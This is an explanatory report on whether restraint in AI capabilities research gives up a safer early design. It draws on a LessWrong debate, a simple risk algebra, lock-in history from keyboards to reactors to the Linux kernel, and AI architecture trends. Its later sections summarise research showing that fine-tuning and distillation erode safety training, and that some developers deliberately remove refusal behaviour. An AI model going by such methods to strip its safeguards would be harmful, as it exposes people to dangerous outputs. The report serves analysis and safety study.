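# Does restricting AI capabilities research forfeit a safer design for later developers to build on?

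## The argument and the concern it answers

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or do the same things more cheaply. Examples include training a larger model and finding a way to get the same results from fewer chips. Safety research, which many in the field call alignment research, is work to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to limit the harm when they do not. People who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have disagreed for years about whether they should do capabilities research themselves. Some think careful people should, because later developers build on the first systems that work, and someone less careful will otherwise choose the design. Others think this work mainly brings dangerous systems sooner, and doubt that later developers would keep whatever made the early ones safe.

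Both positions appear briefly in a comment thread on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. The thread is under TinkerBird's *Fighting For Our Lives* (21 February 2023), a post that called on ordinary people to organise against the danger from AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can). TinkerBird wanted to slow down capabilities research and speed up alignment research. A reader objected to the slowdown, writing that by working on capabilities, people on the forum could create "a trail, a path to a working system that is probably safe". Others would extend the existing code and explore around it rather than start over, as programmers have done with the Linux operating system. In the reader's view, people who obstruct capabilities research leave the approach to whoever builds AGI in their place.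 This report calls this the early-design argument.

The reader also argued that an AGI built early would need scarce hardware, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars' worth for a single copy, so it would have few places to escape to and few robots to use. The reader added that if it were dangerous, people would see direct evidence of that, and that alignment researchers need capable systems to test their theories on. *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* makes a related argument that if large neural networks had risen later and in a shorter burst, safety groups such as Redwood Research would have had less time to do their work.

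These claims are about timing, and whether they are true doesn't depend on what happens to early designs. A contributor to *What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help* described the general form of the argument and rejected it. The argument is that the most important safety work happens just before powerful AI arrives, and that this work will go better if that moment comes sooner, so it should be brought forward. The contributor doubted the first premise and thought the second relied on guessing the order in which obstacles to AGI will be overcome. Someone could accept all of that criticism and still believe that early designs persist.

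In response to the point about early evidence, TinkerBird was "not willing to bet the Earth" that a disaster which kills many people would come before one that kills everyone, and said people should treat a 1% chance of doom as nearly 100%. TinkerBird was more receptive to the early-design argument. TinkerBird called the reader's points good, hoped for a "survivable disaster" that would shock people into acting, and later described capabilities research as "playing with fire". Nobody in the exchange explained why later developers would not build on a safer early design.

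The 1% rule doesn't settle the matter either. It treats any chance of catastrophe above 1% as near certainty, which is sensible when one option is safe. But the reader complained that holding back is also dangerous, since somebody else then builds the system. If both options carry more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, the rule cannot rank them.

### The acceleration concern

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, put the case against capabilities work more forcefully in *Request* (2023). He called pushing the frontier "highly anti-social" and asked people who do it for its own sake to stop. Behind this is the acceleration concern, which is that capabilities work brings dangerous systems sooner and leaves less time for safety research and for governments to write laws and learn how to enforce them.

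Soares's request applied only to pushing the frontier "by your own hands and for that direct purpose". It did not cover every action that might advance capabilities by accident, and Soares accepted that much alignment research might do so.

He had reason to allow for that, because the two kinds of research overlap. *When is AI safety research harmful* describes two ways safety work adds to capabilities. Better control makes a system more useful to its owners, and some safety methods need new abilities before they can work. For example, a system that learns what people value may first need a very good model of human psychology. The first obstacle listed in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is that alignment and capabilities are likely to be entangled. So a rule against anything that advances capabilities would also stop a good deal of safety research. The early-design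 argument more specifically defends deliberate capabilities work by people who do it for the sake of safety.

### Who builds AI, and what it means to restrict them

The frontier means the most capable AI systems and the few developers who build them. In December 2026 those developers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They train very large models at great expense and sell access to them. Other developers, among them Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China, have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Many more companies build products on someone else's large model instead of training their own. Universities and independent researchers publish methods that all of these groups can use. The "later developers" in the early-design argument could be any of them, and they would inherit different things. A company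 that downloads an open-weight model has the model itself, while a rival laboratory may have only a published idea.

"Restricting" capabilities research can mean anything from one person turning down a job to a treaty. At the smallest scale, a researcher who fears AI can refuse to work on capabilities or leave a company that develops them. 307th, a LessWrong user who defends capabilities work, thinks this achieves little because many people and organisations see AI only as a source of economic benefit. 307th expects that progress would continue even if every worried researcher left tomorrow, and that the people still building AI would be "selected for not caring about AI risk".

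Researchers can also keep working and withhold what they find. This slows the spread of methods, but 307th points to a drawback. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two professors who warn about AI risk, have credibility because they published capabilities research, and a community that discourages such publication will produce fewer people like them. Secrecy also conflicts with the early-design argument, because other developers can hardly build on a design they have never seen.

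A whole company can pause by not training a stronger model for some months while its competitors carry on. Like the researcher's choices, this is unilateral restraint, in which one person or company holds back while others stay free to continue.

A national law applies to every developer in a country, but internationally it may amount to one country's unilateral restraint. The commenters under TinkerBird's post disagreed about whether such a law would be enough. One thought that voters could get laws passed and that governments could use economic and military pressure to force rogue states to comply. Another replied that laws against AI research would only push it into countries without them. An international agreement would address that objection, provided governments can check that the others comply, for example by tracking the specialised chips that training requires. A restriction is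 fully binding only if it applies to every relevant developer and someone enforces it.

The early-design argument is strongest against unilateral restraint, because less careful developers keep building when a careful one stops. If a binding restriction is enforced, everyone stops, so nobody uses the interval to choose a worse design. 307th complains that critics of the AI companies blur this distinction when they ask individuals to withdraw and cite the benefits of a worldwide stop. The complaint is fair, but people who use the early-design argument against a binding restriction blur the distinction too. A careful person may have a reason to stay in the field while others are free to race, but that reason doesn't justify opposing a rule that would stop everyone.

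Many people seem to hold both views. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Ishual and Bagiński, describes safety-minded researchers who join AI companies even though they think the race between those companies is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control. Many of these researchers would prefer a ban. The reader in the LessWrong thread was considering a different case, a choice by every forum user with the right knowledge and career, "a few thousand people" in all. Acting together, they could matter much more than one person, but they could not bind anyone else.

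### What has to be true

The early-design argument has five premises:

- Someone will build powerful AI anyway. If careful people could prevent it by staying away, they would have no need to improve its design.
- People can recognise the safer design early, before it is clear which approach will win.
- Later developers keep early designs. This is where lock-in comes in, meaning a technology's hold on its users once switching to another costs more than it seems worth.
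- Later systems inherit the safety along with the design. A developer might copy how a system works and drop the precautions that made it safe.
- The gain in safety outweighs the time lost.

A comment under *Critch on career advice for junior AI x-risk concerned* most plainly shows the need to pick a winner in advance. It suggests comparing rival approaches to AI, forecasting which could most easily develop into a secure system, and then working to advance that one. Its analogy is the programming language C, whose way of storing text causes security flaws that a large industry exists to guard against. Nobody would need that industry if C had never become popular. The example illustrates well how much a popular design can matter, but it gives less reason for confidence in forecasting, because it looks back at a known flaw in a language that is already popular.

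Some arguments for taking part in dangerous work do not depend on all five premises. *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* cites John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the first nuclear weapons and later shaped American deterrence policy. The post credits that policy with helping to avert nuclear war. Even if one accepts this history, von Neumann's influence came from advising a government, not from other countries copying a safer bomb. The case supports the idea that people who take part get a say in what happens next, which could be true of AI even if every early design is discarded.

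### Weighing the design against the time

A little algebra makes it easier to see what the premises are doing. Suppose two designs compete to become the common basis for later systems, and the safer one has a chance q of winning. Let Rs be the chance of catastrophe if the safer design wins and Ru the chance if the less safe one does. Leaving timing aside, the overall risk is

q × Rs + (1 − q) × Ru

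Capabilities work by careful people raises q by some amount Δq. Putting q + Δq in place of q lowers the risk by Δq × (Ru − Rs). But the same work also brings dangerous systems T months sooner. If each month of preparation removes h from the risk, losing T months adds h × T. The work therefore lowers risk only if

Δq × (Ru − Rs) > h × T

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the work adds 5 percentage points to the safer design's chance of becoming the common basis (Δq = 0.05). Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 30% with the less safe design (Ru = 0.30) and 15% with the safer one (Rs = 0.15), and that a month of preparation removes half a percentage point of risk (h = 0.005). The work then reduces risk by 0.05 × (0.30 − 0.15), or 0.0075. Each month of preparation lost adds 0.005, so the work is worth doing if it shortens preparation by less than a month and a half.

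Each premise affects the formula. If nobody else would build powerful AI, Ru is the wrong baseline, because the alternative to the careful design is no system. If careful people misjudge which design is safer, Ru − Rs turns negative and their work adds risk even before counting the lost time. If later developers readily switch designs, Δq is close to zero. Rs also has to describe the systems that people eventually build, which may be much less safe than the first one. If later developers keep the design but lose half of its safety advantage, Rs rises to 0.225, the gain falls to 0.00375, and in the example losing even one month outweighs the gain.

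People sometimes excuse capabilities work on the grounds that one person hardly changes the date. In the thread, the reader expected it to bring the first AGI forward only "slightly". But someone whose work barely moves the date may barely move the choice of design either, and what counts is the ratio. Dividing both sides of the inequality by T and by the gap in risk gives

Δq / T > h / (Ru − Rs)

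With the invented numbers, the right-hand side is about 0.033, so each month lost must raise the chance of the safer design by at least 3.3 percentage points. The same threshold applies to a junior engineer and a company of thousands. The early-design argument therefore favours work that affects which approach other developers adopt much more than how quickly they progress. Work that mostly makes the existing approach faster or cheaper has a low ratio of added chance to months lost, however careful the person doing it.

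The reader's own example suggests how large T could be. The reader remarked that if Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, really did spur the creation of OpenAI, then he personally took several years off the time until the first AGI. At 0.005 a month, losing three years subtracts 0.18. That is more than the entire gap of 0.15 between the two designs, so even certainty that the safer one would win could not make up for the loss. The value of a month is unlikely to stay constant over three years, and the figures are made up, but losing years is clearly more serious than losing weeks.

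An estimate that ignores lost time can make capabilities work look much better. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* imagines a brilliant person who believes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be safer if it came from language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. The post supposes that this person's effort can make any one thing 10% more or less likely. Making language models safer lowers the chance of doom by one percentage point, and helping them reach superintelligence first lowers it by almost three points more. The author warns readers not to take the numbers seriously and points out that some of these things may be far harder to change than others. But the calculation omits lost time (T), so any real safety gap and any influence are enough to justify the work. At the invented rate of half a point per month, six months of lost time would cancel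 the extra three points. The calculation also includes a third option, making the rival kind of AI safer, which comes out another point ahead of capabilities work.

For a restriction, the inequality works in reverse, because holding back gives up Δq and gains T. When one company pauses, T may be small because its competitors are still moving the frontier, but a binding restriction gains the time for everyone. With the same invented numbers, if all developers stop for twelve months and each month still removes half a point of risk, the pause lowers risk by 0.06. That is eight times the 0.0075 that the careful company's work would have gained. The same estimates could therefore support both a careful company's research while its rivals are free to continue and a law that halts all of them.

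## When an early design is kept and when it is replaced

The early-design argument depends on later developers extending what already exists. The LessWrong reader who made the argument in *How do you address the “capabilities overhang” argument?* called this "evolutionary lock in". Economists have debated since the 1980s when it happens. They agree that an early choice can last for decades but disagree about whether markets often get stuck with a bad one. For AI, it also matters why the first adopters chose a design, since safety may not have been the reason.

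### How a small lead becomes permanent

The standard model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur. His *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) works out the model step by step, and his *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) presents it in the form most later writers cite.

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Users arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out. Each takes whichever technology benefits them most at that moment and then keeps it. Half of the users, called type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each technology also becomes more beneficial as more people use it, because engineers learn from that use and improve it.

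An outside observer knows all of this except the order in which users arrive. To the observer, each arrival is as likely to be an R as an S. The arrival order stands for the small historical events that economic models leave out.

Suppose a user gets a benefit of 10 from their preferred technology and 5 from the other before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its benefit.

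| | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|
| R user | 10 + 2 × earlier adopters of A | 5 + 2 × earlier adopters of B |
| S user | 5 + 2 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 2 × earlier adopters of B |

If an R user arrives first, they take A, which is worth 10 to them, over B, which is worth 5. If an S user comes next, A is worth 7 to them and B is worth 10, so they take B, and each technology has one user. Three R users then arrive in a row, which leaves A with four users and B with one. A is now worth 5 + 2 × 4 = 13 to the next S user and B is worth 10 + 2 × 1 = 12, so they take A, even though they would prefer B if both had the same number of users. After that everyone takes A, and each new user widens its lead.

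With these numbers, a technology wins once it leads by three. The lead moves up or down by one with each arrival and takes nine arrivals on average to reach three in either direction. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning, so someone who knew every payoff in the table still couldn't predict the winner.

This lends some support to the early-design argument, because it suggests that a small early push can have a large effect. If a sponsor persuades one extra user to take A before anyone else arrives, A's chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Two extra users raise it to 5/6. A late push achieves much less. Suppose B has won and twenty more users have followed, so that it leads by 23. The sponsor would then need 21 extra users of A to reopen the contest, and A would still have only a 1/6 chance of winning. An early push works equally well for the more dangerous design.

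Lock-in also needs returns that keep growing. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out, so new users turn to alternatives and several technologies share the market. Arthur found that two technologies can also share a market if their returns grow for a while and then level off.

Arthur's model differs from AI development in other ways. Users in the model choose once, whereas a frontier developer chooses again whenever it trains a new AI model from scratch. An early lead should therefore constrain the developer less than it constrains the owner of a steam engine. Arthur also pointed out that a technology usually exists in many versions. In 1904, for example, buyers could choose among dozens of kinds of steam car. So a careful developer might see its general approach win while the version it thought safe disappears.

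### Whether markets keep the worse design

Neither technology is better in the worked example, but Arthur used a simpler case to show how a worse technology could win. All users are alike, and the first adopter gets a benefit of 10 from A or 4 from B. B improves faster and would be the better choice once more than thirty people had adopted it. But each newcomer gets more from A at the time they choose, so nobody ever adopts B.

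The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of an early design that was kept. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters in 1873 so that the type bars of his machine would jam less often. Remington made about a thousand of these typewriters. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers soon had to copy it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) presents this as an industry settling too early on the wrong system. In David's account, the layout that August Dvorak designed in the 1930s is so much better that a typist recovers the cost of retraining within ten days. People stay with QWERTY because Dvorak machines are hard to find, which is in turn because so few people train on them.

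The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the trials most favourable to Dvorak's layout were badly designed. They also pointed to a 1956 trial for the US government, which found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. If they are right, QWERTY lasted because replacing it was never worthwhile.

They later widened the criticism to the theory. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, complained that writers on the subject run together three claims of very different strength:

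- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Two video formats might be equally good, and the market happens to settle on one.
- In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it.
- In third-degree path dependence, the mistake was avoidable. Someone knew enough, or could have found out, and there was a practical way to get the better result.

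The early-design argument requires third-degree path dependence. It assumes that careful people can recognise the better choice in time and that without them other developers will choose worse. First-degree path dependence would also make a design last, but it wouldn't matter which design won. In a second-degree case, developers would settle on a dangerous design, but nobody could have known it was dangerous at the time, so careful people couldn't have steered towards the safer one.

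Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare because people can anticipate a technology's later benefits and act on them, which Arthur's simple example leaves out. If users know that B will be better once many people have it, and expect many to adopt it, they choose B from the start. If only a few people know this, they can profit from it. For example, the owner of B can subsidise the first users and recover the cost from later ones. For the market to settle on A anyway, somebody must know that B is better and fail to profit from it, while most users know little beyond the benefits each technology offers today.

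Their main historical case is the contest between Betamax and VHS, two formats for home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. VHS used a larger cassette, which could hold more tape. RCA launched its VHS machine in the summer of 1977 with a four-hour recording time, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. The later product beat the early leader even though users gained from owning the same format as their friends and the rental shops.

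Some laboratory evidence points the same way. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 experiment in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product. They found no case of this happening, and concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

This is good evidence about products whose buyers enjoy the benefits themselves, but weaker evidence about safety. A buyer who wanted to record a whole film had good reason to pay for longer tapes. But if a safer AI system makes a catastrophe less likely, nearly all the benefit goes to people who never bought it, so its owner can't charge for most of that benefit or afford the subsidy that Liebowitz and Margolis describe. An avoidable mistake is therefore more plausible with safety than with keyboards.

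That only partly supports the early-design argument. It suggests that careful people can't rely on the market to find the safer design, which is a reason to build it themselves. But it also suggests that users would leave a safe early design for a riskier one that did more for them, much as video buyers left Beta.

### A reactor chosen for submarines

Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because accidents there harm people who had no part in choosing the design. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core, came to dominate the industry even though many engineers considered other types better. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes this mainly to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. By the time a civilian market appeared, American companies had years of experience with light water and a design they could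 enlarge. The first full-scale civilian plant in the United States, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used a reactor from the naval programme. In the 1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices and lost money on them, but gained customers and more experience.

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. Britain opened its gas-cooled plant at Calder Hall in 1956, a year before the light-water plant at Shippingport. France also developed gas-cooled reactors, but gave them up for light water in 1969. An early start in the civilian market wasn't enough to beat light water, which had a sponsor with a military budget and later had manufacturers willing to take losses.

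Reactor design continued to reflect the navy's priorities after the navy's role had ended. A submarine needs a compact reactor, but a compact core that produces a lot of power heats up quickly if it loses its cooling water, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. The industry dealt with this mostly by adding emergency cooling systems and strong containment buildings to the existing design. It is harder to say whether another design would have been safer overall. Large graphite cores heat up more slowly, but graphite reactors have also had serious accidents, including the Windscale fire of 1957.

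The navy's determined sponsorship of one reactor design set the course of an industry, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to establish a safer AI design. But it took far more than a working prototype, and the navy didn't choose the reactor for civilian safety. A careful AI company would have to spend on a similar scale while selling to customers who, like the navy, mostly want something other than safety.

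### C, C++ and Rust in the Linux kernel

The LessWrong reader's example was Linux. Its founder, Linus Torvalds, kept the programming language C++ out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and as the reader noted, that decision still holds. Developers tried C++ briefly in 1992 but dropped it, and the kernel is still written mostly in C.

It is an odd example for an argument about safety, though, because C lets a program write past the end of a block of memory or keep using memory it has already given back. Attackers exploit both kinds of error to take control of computers. The kernel's developers kept these risks by staying with C, but switching to C++ would not have removed them, since it allows the same errors. The example still shows that an early decision can preserve a design for decades, whether or not the design is safe.

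Rust, a newer language, rules out most such errors by checking how a program uses memory before the program runs. The kernel's maintainers first accepted Rust code as an experiment in version 6.1, at the end of 2022, more than thirty years after Linux began. In December 2025 they declared the experiment over and kept Rust. DevClass' *Rust boosted by permanent adoption for Linux kernel code* (2025) quotes Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust for Linux project, as saying "Rust is here to stay". According to the announcement Ojeda submitted, quoted in Greg KH's reply on the kernel mailing list (2025), Rust code already runs in millions of Android devices.

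The kernel's move to Rust is under way but incomplete. According to the slides in *Rust for Linux* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025), the lines of Rust in the kernel more than quadrupled in a year. DevClass reports that the maintainers of the graphics code expect to stop accepting new drivers (kernel code that operates particular devices) written in C within about a year of the December decision. In February 2026 a commenter on the Linux news site LWN said that Rust was only in support code and a few drivers, not yet in the "real kernel". In *Lines by C vs Rust*, Ojeda (2026) replied that drivers are real kernel code, and that the Rust code on Android includes Binder, an essential component that lets programs communicate with each other. But Ojeda agreed that the parts every Linux system must include can't yet depend on Rust, because the tools for compiling it don't support every kind of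 machine.

Linux developers built on their existing C code for thirty years. When they finally adopted a safer language, they wrote new parts in Rust and left the old C in place. That made the switch practical, but the old risks remain wherever the old code does. If an unsafe early AI design lasted in the same way, developers could surround it with safer parts for years before they replaced its core.

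The kernel also has maintainers, led by Torvalds, who can keep C++ out of the official version. No one has that power over AI, because each large company runs its own software and can train its next model however it likes.

### Architectures, chips and training methods in AI

In AI, the clearest candidate for lock-in is the transformer, the architecture (the basic arrangement of calculations) behind nearly all large language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it. A transformer uses an operation called attention, which weighs each word of a text against the others. It can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas earlier language models, called recurrent networks, read one word at a time, which left much of a modern chip idle.

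Recurrent networks had been the standard design for language work, with textbooks, software and a large research community behind them, but researchers abandoned them within about three years once the transformer did better. Switching was also easy compared with replacing a power station or an operating system, because a laboratory could write a few hundred lines of new code and train a new model on the same chips with the same data.

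The transformer would be harder to displace now. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, explained part of the reason in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that research ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software of the day, not because they are better than the alternatives. Researchers had the main ideas behind deep neural networks by the 1980s, but the networks only became practical decades later, on graphics chips that companies had developed for video games. Hooker's example of an idea that current hardware may be holding back is the capsule network, a design for recognising images whose operations run slowly on those chips. Researchers can't afford to test such an idea at scale, so it is hard for them to learn whether it is any good.

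Since Hooker wrote, chip companies have fitted their products more closely to the transformer. Nvidia advertised a "Transformer Engine" in the data-centre chips it announced in 2022, and programmers have spent years making attention faster. This is an example of Arthur's growing returns, because each new user of transformers makes such work more worthwhile. A rival architecture begins without chips and software tuned to it.

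In June 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released M1, a model that used linear attention instead of standard attention in most of its attention layers. Linear attention needs less computation for long texts, whereas doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons in standard attention. For its next model, M2, released in October, MiniMax went back to standard attention throughout. Its engineers explained that linear attention had shown weaknesses in complicated reasoning at larger scale, and that the software for running it was much less mature. The second reason is what Arthur's model predicts, but the first suggests that the older design was also better for the purpose.

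Other developers continued to combine standard attention with alternatives. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (October 2025) both use about three layers of linear attention for every layer of standard attention. Moonshot reported that its version needed up to 75% less memory to keep track of a long text. Alibaba used the mixed design again in its much larger Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Nvidia, whose chips helped the transformer succeed, has also released models that combine attention with a different architecture called Mamba.

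Architectures can appear to be converging or changing, depending on how closely one looks. Sebastian Raschka compared the leading open-weight models in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025) and remarked on how similar they still were in structure to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) closely followed the architecture of DeepSeek's V3, changing a few of its dimensions. At that level, developers do build on what exists. Yet several of them have replaced most of the attention layers, the component named in the title of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), while keeping the rest. Less is known about the strongest American models because their developers publish little about their internal design.

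Training methods have changed much faster. Until 2024 developers mostly trained language models to predict human-written text and then adjusted them to give answers that people liked. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning that led to good answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a method of this kind. It rewarded its existing V3 model for correct answers to maths and programming problems, without first showing the model examples of how to reason. On a set of American competition problems the model's accuracy rose from about 16% to 71%. Within months most leading developers were selling reasoning models.

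They all did this without giving up the transformer. They changed the training on top of it, which largely determines what a system tries to do. Someone who favoured language models in 2022 because they mostly imitated human writing would have seen that reason weaken within three years, even though the architecture prevailed.

### What an early design needs to last

An early AI design is most likely to last if it keeps improving with use and rival designs can't use those improvements. The transformer meets the first condition better than the second. Chips and software keep getting better suited to it, but much of the same equipment also runs architectures that mix transformer layers with other kinds. Developers can replace one kind of layer at a time, as Linux developers can replace one driver at a time, instead of switching all at once.

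Whether a design is replaced depends as much on the gain from switching as on the cost, though *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* points out that later gains count for less. In AI the gain can be very large, as it was with reinforcement learning, and a company that doesn't switch may lose its customers. A safe design that is also the most capable and cheapest could therefore last a long time. A less capable safe design would need a strong sponsor, or a rule that keeps competitors from abandoning it.

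The safety also has to come from a part of the design that developers keep. Precautions in the training method are easier to lose than precautions that depend on the architecture, because developers revise their training with every model.

Even moderately frequent replacement makes the early-design argument much weaker. In the earlier invented example, careful capabilities work lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.0075, enough to make up for a month and a half of lost preparation. Suppose developers have an 80% chance of keeping the design in each new generation of models, and its safety advantage disappears once they drop it. The chance that it survives five generations is 0.8^5, or about 33%. The expected reduction in risk then falls to about 0.0025, enough to make up for two weeks. If the chance of keeping the design is 95% per generation, it has a 77% chance of surviving all five, and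 the expected reduction makes up for a little over a month.

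## What later AI systems inherit from earlier ones

Developers can keep an early AI design and still lose what made it safe. They can build on earlier systems by downloading a model and training it further, training a new model on a stronger one's answers, or using a training method that another company has described. They also train on text from the internet, which now includes a great deal by and about earlier AI systems.

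In each case developers have a stronger reason to preserve capability than safety. They choose a starting point because it performs well, and if the new model performs worse, somebody soon notices. A loss of safety may never show up in ordinary use. Developers are therefore likely to select for capability in every successor, but to keep safety only when doing so takes few resources, makes the product more useful, or is required by a law or a customer. Experiments since 2023 mostly fit this expectation, though a few striking results do not.

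### Downloaded models

A downloaded open-weight model includes the changes that safety training made to its parameters. Many developers then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or customer-service conversations. Fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and models changed in two or more rounds account for 7%, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

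Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters that safety training adjusted. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens a model's safety training. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, both of which refused most harmful requests. They trained each model for one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests forbidden by the two companies' policies and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Another ordinary dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect.

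Qi and colleagues suggest two explanations. A model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns something new, and training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. They also tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data. With 250 such examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell to 21.8%, still about four times the original level, and using 1,000 did not lower it further.

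Newer models show the same problem. In *SafeGene* (2026), which covered five model families and four tasks, fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that a model goes along with) from 32.21% to 39.91%. Averages like this hide a lot of variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that measured safety depended on the dataset, the length of training and even the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets details such as the order of the examples. A developer therefore can't rely on somebody else's test of a similar model.

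When developers build a new model from a released one, often nobody tests it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a company's safety evaluation before release covers only the model it releases, and that no mechanism exists for evaluating the models others make from it. Some of these developers don't want the safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) draws a varied sample from about 2,700 descendants of four small open-weight models. The sample includes models for programming and for screening harmful content, but also some whose makers deliberately removed the tendency to refuse requests.

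Safety training might last longer if it came earlier. Developers usually add it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. SafeLM's developers instead built safety into the small model's pretraining text by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages in a safer form and turning the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, gave SafeLM and an ordinary model of the same size identical safety training, then fine-tuned both on school maths problems. SafeLM kept most of its safety, while the ordinary model became much more likely to answer harmful requests.

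However, SafeLM did far worse on tests of general ability. A company looking for a model to build a product on would probably choose the ordinary one.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The simplest way is to fine-tune the student to reproduce the teacher's answers. If the developer can see the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word, the student can learn to match those too, which conveys more information per example. Neither method gives the student the teacher's parameters. If the developer only asks the teacher about maths, the answers contain no examples of refusing a dangerous request for the student to learn from.

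DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1 went through a training stage with a safety component built from 106,000 prompts that annotators had marked as safe or unsafe. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from R1, but documented no safety training for them. The company could have repeated the safety stage, since it was distilling its own model, but it apparently passed on R1's reasoning without that stage. Other researchers later tested six of the distilled models and worked to make safer versions, as described in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

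Distillation can also weaken safety that the student model already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures this in three student models that learned from a teacher's answers to harmless instructions. All three became less safe on most tests. For a student from Google's Gemma family, the attack success rate on one test rose by 35.32 percentage points when the training examples used the standard chat format, which marks who is speaking, and by 3.14 points when they didn't.

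A student model, trained to imitate a teacher model, may inherit the teacher's faults more readily than its strengths. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that students disproportionately pick up the teacher's wrong answers, and that this effect is stronger when training relies more on the teacher.

Shang and colleagues showed that distillation can pass on safety when a developer uses it for that purpose. They used an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model as the student and SafeLM as the teacher. The student wrote its own responses to safety-related prompts and was trained to bring its probabilities for each word closer to SafeLM's. Later fine-tuning on maths raised the student's attack success rate by 5.00 points, compared with 11.58 points for the same model with ordinary safety training. The student also averaged 48.20% on tests of general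 ability, compared with 27.42% for SafeLM. The method improved larger Llama models too. A small, safe and rather weak model can therefore make more capable models safer without making them equally weak, but this requires extra training.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, recount two of Anthropic's complaints about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send its model Claude over 16 million prompts. In June, it accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign yet. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

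In September, the US National Security Agency and other agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

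EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies, so its contribution is hard to judge. One clue is that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Distillation may be difficult to prevent. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, thinks that companies may be able to block direct attempts but that rivals can also buy records of conversations from third parties.

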